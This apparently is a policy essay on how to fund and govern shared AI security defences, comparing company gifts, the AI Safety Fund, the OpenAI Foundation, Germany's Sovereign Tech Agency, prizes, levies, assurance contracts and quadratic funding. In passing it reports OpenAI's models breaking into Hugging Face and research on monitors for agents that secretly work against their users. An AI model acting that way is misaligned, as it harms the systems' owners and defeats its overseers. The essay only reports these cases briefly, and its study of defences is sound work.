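Alliance members also have commercial reasons to support open models. Nvidia sells chips, and its customers have more money for chips if the models are free. Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers that can run open models, Hugging Face hosts them, and Mistral and Reflection make them. The alliance argues on its website that when many organisations can adapt capable models, "rivalry extends beyond model developers to chips, applications, and services", which are markets where many of its members sell.

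OpenAI and Anthropic, which had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, also stood to gain from greater scrutiny of them, as did other closed-model developers, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, said such scrutiny could protect the biggest companies from competition. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield companies like Anthropic but said that had never been his goal.

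These interests affect which defences each side offers, whichever side is right. Nvidia has little commercial reason to help OpenAI's vetting programme reach more small companies, and OpenAI has little reason to make GLM-5.2 easier to install.

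## Ways to fund and govern shared defences for AI

Nvidia and OpenAI mostly pay for defences that suit their own businesses, so someone else has to pay for the rest. Charities, governments and prize contests already fund some of these, and economists have designed contracts and matching schemes that make free riding less attractive. Someone also has to decide who may use each tool and who maintains it.

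### Gifts from AI companies

A company can make a gift quickly because it needs only its own approval. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to helping the operators of essential services defend themselves. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* lists training, technical support, partnerships and subsidised access to its security models and products. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) pointed out that the company was facing increased scrutiny after its models broke into Hugging Face. Wanting good publicity is a respectable reason to give, but that motive weakens when news coverage fades.

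The giver also sets the price of a gift in kind. Suppose OpenAI gives a water company access that has a list price of $1 million and costs OpenAI $300,000 to provide. If the water company would have paid only $50,000 for such a service, the gift is worth about $50,000 to it. OpenAI could honestly report any of these three figures as the amount it gave.

Most of this money also pays for the use of a service, which ends when the subsidy does. A smaller gift from OpenAI is more likely to have a lasting benefit. In April the company offered $10 million in credits for its models to groups working on open-source security, vulnerability research and critical infrastructure, according to *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names* (Tarre, 2026). A group that uses the credits to repair open-source code can publish the patch, which everyone can keep using after the credits run out.

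### The AI Safety Fund

Donors can also pool their money, so that a researcher who tests one company's models does not depend on that company alone for funding. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did this in October 2023, together with philanthropists including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the total at just over $10 million. Amazon and Meta, which joined the forum later, are not listed as donors but can use the published results as freely as anyone.

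In December 2025 the fund announced more than $5 million for 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly work against their users, and the University of Illinois is assessing the cybersecurity risks of agents that operate computers. An earlier grant helped the nonprofit SecureBio build a test of whether AI models could assist dangerous virology work, according to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*.

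The fund announced the grants about a year after it asked for proposals. That delay is tolerable for research but far too long for a guard model that attackers can learn to evade in weeks. Judging by their titles, all 11 grants pay for new work rather than for maintaining existing tools.

The fund has lost some of its independence too. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, originally ran it but announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, then took over and now manages grants for testing developers' models. Nothing suggests that the forum has favoured its members, but a researcher with damaging findings about a member might reasonably worry about getting another grant. The forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects and has not announced any new funding.

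### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could refill such a fund many times. It held assets worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Almost all of that is a stake in OpenAI. The Foundation has promised $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience", its term for reducing the risks of AI, but Associated Press (2025) noted it had not said how quickly it would pay out the money.

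Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience programme, sets out four areas for its funding in *Resilience in the age of AI*: biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. He wants independent institutions to evaluate models and public infrastructure to verify that companies deploy them safely. Those aims cover much of what shared testing tools need.

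The table compares what the Foundation has promised, approved and paid. The figures for its other programmes come from Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026) and the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The December totals come from a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $25 billion | Health and AI resilience | Pledge without a timetable |
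| Whole of 2025 | about $41 million | Over 200 organisations | Awarded |
| June 2026 | over $130 million | AI resilience | Nearly final |
| September 2026 | over $125 million | Open health data | Grants announced, with examples |
| October 2026 | $50 million | 163 community nonprofits | Recipients named |
| December 2026 | $1 billion | All programmes, over eight months | Approved, with several hundred million paid |

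Nobody outside the OpenAI Foundation can tell how much of the money it has paid out went to resilience. In June Zaremba promised to name the recipients soon, but on 1 October the Foundation's home page still linked to the June post as its latest news on the subject.

The $1 billion is about 0.6% of the Foundation's assets. American private foundations generally have to spend about 5% of their investments each year, which would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation. The rule does not apply to it because it is legally a public charity. The Foundation's shares could also fall sharply after a serious AI accident, just when defenders needed help. Even at half their value, they would cover every project in this field, so whether the Foundation decides to spend the money matters more than how much it has.

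The OpenAI Foundation's board has a conflict of interest when deciding which shared defences to fund. Nine of its 11 directors, all except Paul Christiano and Zico Kolter, also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critique by campaigners. Those nine would have to approve a grant for a testing tool that might embarrass OpenAI as it prepares to sell shares to the public. The Foundation could avoid this conflict by giving a lump sum to an independent body that would choose the projects.

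Mahajan and Trefethen justify the health grants by arguing that for some valuable data sets "no individual institution has enough incentive or capacity to fund them". A shared set of examples for retraining guard models has the same problem.

### Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency

Governments can pay for upkeep that brings no publicity. The German government's Sovereign Tech Fund, now part of the Sovereign Tech Agency, pays developers to maintain open-source software that many others depend on. The fund's original plan, *SovereignTechFund Machbarkeitsstudie*, proposed about 30 projects a year, each receiving between €50,000 and €500,000 over six to 24 months. Some grants have since been larger. KDE, which makes a free desktop for Linux, received more than €1 million (Nestor, 2026, *KDE Receives Over €1M from Sovereign Tech Fund for Software Development*).

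The Sovereign Tech Agency's *Applications Open* requires applicants to belong to the community around the software, or to have the support of that community or the maintainer. The rule keeps the fund from paying outsiders to write changes that the maintainer then has to review and reject. Many of the AI companies that scan open-source code for flaws have no such rule.

Applicants have asked for far more money than the fund has made available. By the time it became an agency in late 2024, the fund had received 500 applications worth €114 million and had made €23.5 million available, according to heise's *More than funding*. In June 2026, Nestor gave a total of €24.6 million for more than 60 projects, but this total is probably out of date because it is so close to the 2024 figure.

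State money also depends on politics. heise's *Budget 2025* reported that a parliamentary committee had added almost €3.4 million to the €15 million first planned for the fund in 2025. The coalition behind the increase collapsed in November 2024, before parliament passed the budget. German taxpayers also pay for software that the whole world uses, so Germany has the same reason to limit its spending as a large firm whose rivals free ride.

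A fund covering more countries would capture more of the benefit. OpenForum Europe's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Public Support Letter v5* (2026) called for at least €350 million over seven years for an EU version of the German fund. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed an instrument for the "maintenance and security upkeep of essential components", as the Open Source Initiative (OSI) reported. The Commission hopes to raise €2 billion over seven years for its whole open-source strategy. FSFE's *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026) compares this with the €264 billion that Europe spends on proprietary software and services every year. Averaged over seven years, the Commission's target is about 0.1% of that annual spending, and upkeep will get only part of it.

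### Prizes

A prize pays only for results, which suits a best-shot good because the sponsor does not have to guess who will make the best tool. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to find systems that could discover and repair software flaws without human help. It offered $29.5 million in prizes. Seven small companies received $1 million each to take part, seven semi-final winners got $2 million each, and the top three finalists shared $8.5 million. Team Atlanta, a group of researchers from universities and Samsung, won the $4 million first prize.

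In the final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source programs and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA put the average cost of a task at about $152. The rules gave more points for repairing a flaw than for finding one, which steered teams towards repair, the scarcer kind of work. They also required finalists to publish their systems.

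Prizes are weaker at funding the work that follows a competition. The winning team gets its money and recognition when the prize is awarded, and earns no more of either by maintaining the code for another three years. DARPA added $1.4 million, about 5% of the main prize money, for teams that integrated their systems into real software. A sponsor could instead hold back a third of each prize and pay it in yearly instalments to whoever keeps the winning tool working, even if that is a different team.

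### Levies and legal duties

A levy makes every developer contribute, including those that would prefer to leave the cost to others. Britain introduced one for gambling in April 2025, after years of relying on donations to treat and study gambling addiction. Some betting companies had given as little as £1 a year. Operators now pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they win from customers, and the government expected the levy to raise up to £100 million a year.

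A 0.1% levy on AI developers with a combined annual revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year, roughly ten times the total the AI Safety Fund has collected. The money would come in even in years without a scandal. But lawmakers would have to decide who counts as a developer. A company that adapts a free Chinese model might owe nothing while its American competitor pays. Companies may also cut their donations once the levy starts, and a finance ministry short of money may spend the proceeds elsewhere.

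The law can require companies to contribute work instead of money. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers that find a flaw in an open-source component to tell its maintainer and share any fix they have written. Manufacturers already have to repair their own products, so sharing a patch takes little extra work and can turn a private repair into a public good. However, the Act doesn't fund patch review, and a maintainer may receive 30 different fixes for the same flaw.

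A similar duty might require AI developers to share an example of any jailbreak that works on several companies' models. It would be harder to enforce, because a regulator can inspect a product for a known flaw but cannot easily tell which jailbreaks a company has noticed.

### A contract that pays firms to sign

The economist Alex Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract in 1998 as a way to fund public goods without compulsion. An ordinary assurance contract, like many crowdfunding campaigns, collects money only if enough people pledge. Tabarrok's version also pays a bonus to those who pledged if the campaign fails.

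Suppose a tool for testing AI agents costs $1 million to build and would be worth $300,000 to each of ten firms. An organiser asks every firm to sign a contract for $110,000. If all ten sign, the organiser collects $1.1 million, builds the tool and keeps $100,000. If any firm refuses, no firm pays, and the organiser drops the project and gives $10,000 to each firm that signed.

A firm that expects the other nine to sign can gain $190,000 by signing and nothing by refusing. It can't free ride, because the tool won't exist if any firm refuses. A firm that expects someone else to refuse still earns $10,000 by signing. Signing is therefore the better choice whatever the others do.

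If the deal requires every signature, a single refusal ends it, so an organiser might settle for nine. The price then has to rise to about $112,000 to cover the cost. The table shows what one firm gains in each case.

| Other firms that sign | Ten needed: sign | Ten needed: refuse | Nine needed: sign | Nine needed: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | $190,000 | $0 | $188,000 | $300,000 |
| 8 | $10,000 | $0 | $188,000 | $0 |
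| 7 or fewer | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |

With nine signatures needed, a firm that expects all the others to sign does best by refusing and using the tool for free. If the firms cannot agree on which one stays out, and all sign with the same probability, that probability is about 94% in equilibrium, and the deal fails roughly one time in eight.

Keeping the threshold at ten lets a single refusal stop the deal. If each firm has a 5% chance of refusing for some unrelated reason, such as a budget freeze, all ten sign only 60% of the time. The organiser still makes about $25,000 on average after paying bonuses. If the chance of refusal is 10%, the deal succeeds 35% of the time and the organiser loses about $20,000 on average. The organiser also has to know roughly what the tool is worth to each firm, and competitors may want legal advice before signing anything together.

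In laboratory experiments reported in *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding* (2021), Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas found that refund bonuses could raise the rate of successful campaigns by half or more. Nobody seems to have used a contract with such bonuses to fund a large AI defence. It would work best for a tool that a few identifiable companies want, and they would have to sign again each year to pay for upkeep.

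### Quadratic funding

Quadratic funding is better suited to a tool with thousands of small users. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl proposed it in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2019). People give to the projects they like, and a matching fund tops up each project's gifts to a total of (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)², where c₁, c₂ and so on are the individual gifts.

A project with 100 gifts of $1 receives 100², or $10,000, of which the matching fund pays $9,900. A project with a single gift of $100 receives (√100)², or $100, and no match. The formula favours many small gifts on the assumption that they show a project benefits many people who would each be tempted to let others pay. Before the Heartbleed flaw, OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations. If that had come as 200 gifts of $10, OpenSSL would have received $400,000 under the formula.

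In theory, quadratic funding produces exactly the best level of supply. In the earlier example of a shared guard model, the large firm acting alone bought a quality of 16, while the best level was 169. Under quadratic funding, each firm does best by giving the square of its stake. The large firm has a stake of 4 and gives 16, and the nine small firms have stakes of 1 and give 1 each, so the project receives (4 + 9)² = 169. A small firm that withheld its gift would save 1 but reduce the total by 25 and lose a benefit of 2, so it does better to contribute. The firms give only 25 in total, so a matching fund has to supply the other 144, and the theory includes no source for that money.

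#### Fake donors and collusion

The formula rewards anyone who can make one donor look like many. Suppose two projects compete for a matching fund of $10,000. One is honest and has 100 real donors who give $1 each. The owner of the other opens 100 fake accounts and gives $1 from each. Both projects qualify for the same match, so each gets $5,000. The cheat also gets the original $100 back, which leaves a profit of $5,000. Nearly all of that comes at the expense of the honest project, which would otherwise have received a match of $9,900.

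Checking identities stops fake accounts but not collusion. A company could ask 100 employees to give $1 each to its favourite tool and refund them later. The employees are real people, so they would pass the check even if none of them cared about the tool.

Gitcoin, a platform that mainly funds software for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, has tried quadratic funding on the largest scale. Its grants programme has distributed more than $50 million since 2019, including the donors' own gifts. Fake accounts became such a problem that Gitcoin began asking donors for proof of identity. In 2024 it adopted a formula that gives less weight to donors who support the same projects. This makes collusion less profitable, but it also penalises genuine communities whose members share interests.

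Popularity has distorted the results too. In an early 2020 round, a Twitter account that promoted Ethereum was a leading recipient in the media category, ahead of projects that did more lasting work. Security tools are at a disadvantage because most people have never heard of them. A round for AI defences would probably need donors who know the field, such as the security teams that use the tools, but there are so few of them that they could collude.

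### Who controls a shared tool

A tool funded by several donors is still at risk if one company can change its licence or withhold the next version. A neutral host should therefore own the project's name, web address, bank account and the digital keys that sign new releases. The Linux Foundation hosts the Open Secure AI Alliance but has no such control over members' tools, like garak. Setting up a host across borders is also slow. Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package* welcomes a planned study of a single legal framework for European foundations, which face 27 national systems.

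Donors should have no vote on releases or test results. They can reasonably decide whether to support a project and ask how it spent their money, but a test is much less useful if a company can delay an unflattering result until after its next product launch. Limiting each donor's share of the budget also helps. If the limit is a quarter, a project that loses its largest donor keeps at least three-quarters of its income. Shadowserver had no such protection when Cisco stopped funding it. However, a strict limit can force a new project to turn down money from the only company willing to fund it.

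#### Open, delayed or vetted access

Open access should be the default, because vetting takes time and tends to exclude small users. Delaying release is useful when the danger of publishing is temporary. An organisation that tests AI models could keep this year's questions private and publish them when next year's set is ready, so that outsiders can check whether the old test was fair. Similarly, developers can publish a ransomware decryptor once the gang has fixed the flaw that the tool exploits.

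Vetted access makes sense when open release would make a defence dangerous or useless, as with lists of child abuse image hashes. The body that vets applicants should publish its criteria, answer within a fixed time and let rejected applicants appeal to someone else. According to Tarre, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber offers several levels of access that depend on trust and validation. This is better than a single yes or no, but OpenAI vets the applicants itself, and some of them will be its competitors.

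#### Upkeep, handover and retirement

Every release should come with a date until which someone promises to maintain it. The Frontier Model Forum has promised to update its new framework on jailbreaks as attacks change and is collecting public comments on it until 21 December 2026. A promise to update is easy to forget if it has no schedule. A funder can make it more reliable by paying in stages. For example, the maker might receive $300,000 of a $500,000 grant at release and $100,000 on each of the next two anniversaries if the tool still works.

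If the maker stops maintaining a shared defence, the host needs the right to appoint a successor and the materials the successor would need to continue the work. The code may be enough for ordinary software, but the maker of a guard model should also deposit the training data, labelling policy and test results, under seal if they are sensitive.

Retiring an outdated guard is more urgent than retiring an outdated decryptor, because victims notice when a decryptor leaves their files locked, whereas users may feel safe while a guard labels attacks as harmless. The host could test each guard against fresh attacks every three months and mark it as unsupported once it catches fewer than 80%. A guard that started at 95% and lost a twentieth of its catch rate each quarter would fall below that threshold after a year. The old version should stay in an archive so that researchers can repeat earlier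 experiments. Software Heritage (2026), a source code archive based in France, has agreed to preserve the projects that Germany's fund supports.

#### What Ostrom's rules are good for

Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals without selling them or handing them to the state. *Governing the Commons* (1990) found that lasting arrangements set clear limits on who could use the resource, let users help make the rules, monitored behaviour, and punished first offences lightly and repeated ones more heavily.

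Many of Ostrom's rules prevent overuse, which is no concern for a file that a million people can copy, so limiting downloads would protect nothing. But the rules can help protect a maintainer's limited time and information that must stay secret to be useful. A project that receives too many AI-written reports could warn anyone who sends a false one, limit them to one report a month after their third false report, and block them after their tenth. Members of a closed jailbreak exchange could likewise agree to suspend anyone who leaks.

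### Matching the money to the defence

The kind of funding that suits a defence depends partly on how quickly the defence becomes outdated, how much secrecy it needs, and whether one large user would pay for it anyway.

A defence that quickly becomes outdated needs steady funding, so a prize or a two-year grant is a poor way to pay for it. Secrecy also limits who can help fund a defence. A public matching round cannot raise money for a collection of jailbreaks that donors are not allowed to see, but a closed exchange can fund one through its members' dues.

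The third test matters because public money can replace private money without adding to it. In the guard model example, the large firm pays until quality reaches 16. If a charity gives 10, the firm pays only 6 and quality stays at 16. The charity raises quality only if it gives more than 16, and by then the firm pays nothing. When a large user is already paying, a charity therefore does better to fund something the user doesn't want, such as support for another language, or to offer matching funds.

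| Defence | How fast it goes stale | Secrecy needed | Would one large user pay? | What fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decryptor | Slowly for old victims | Until the gang fixes its mistake | Security firms often do, for publicity | Company gifts, with delayed release |
| Malware feeds and flaw lists | Within days | Little | Often, until it leaves | State money or a levy, with open access |
| Collection of jailbreaks | Within weeks | High | The largest developers would | Members' dues, with vetted access |
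| General guard model | Within months | Little | Only for its own needs | Company gift for the first version, then public money for retraining |
| Testing framework | Slowly | Little | Yes | The main user, with a neutral host |
| Private test questions | When they leak | High | No, since developers prefer their own | State money or a levy, with delayed release |
| Repairs to common software | Constantly | Brief | Rarely | A maintenance fund like Germany's |

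These matches imply that current funding is in the wrong places. Companies and prize sponsors already pay for first versions, and the AI Safety Fund pays for research. No one dependably pays for the daily work on feeds, guard models and common software, or for test questions that developers did not choose. State funds and levies fit these needs best. The OpenAI Foundation could also pay for them if it gave the money to a body that OpenAI's directors do not control.

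The third test is the easiest to get wrong, because a company that hopes for a public grant has an incentive to say it would not pay. Past spending is better evidence than a statement of intent. If a firm has funded a tool for three years and still uses it every day, a funder should doubt that the firm is about to stop paying for it.

The most serious objection is that the most suitable funding will come too late. OpenForum Europe's proposal is based on a study from July 2025, the Commission announced its strategy almost a year later, and the EU's next seven-year budget does not start until 2028. A levy would take at least as long. Even a badly designed gift from an AI company can protect a hospital next month, but requiring a neutral host and a divided board could delay the gift or drive the donor away.

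That objection is right for a first version. Funders should accept the quick gift and focus on a few terms that take little time to agree, such as an open licence, a deposit of the training data and money for two years of upkeep. The objection is weaker for maintenance, because a gap in 2028 is as harmful as one today and there is still time to prepare for it. However, AI may change so fast that today's guard models and testing tools are worthless by then, which would waste careful plans to hand them over. Funders would then do better to pay for standing teams of maintainers, who can move to the next tool when the current one stops working.
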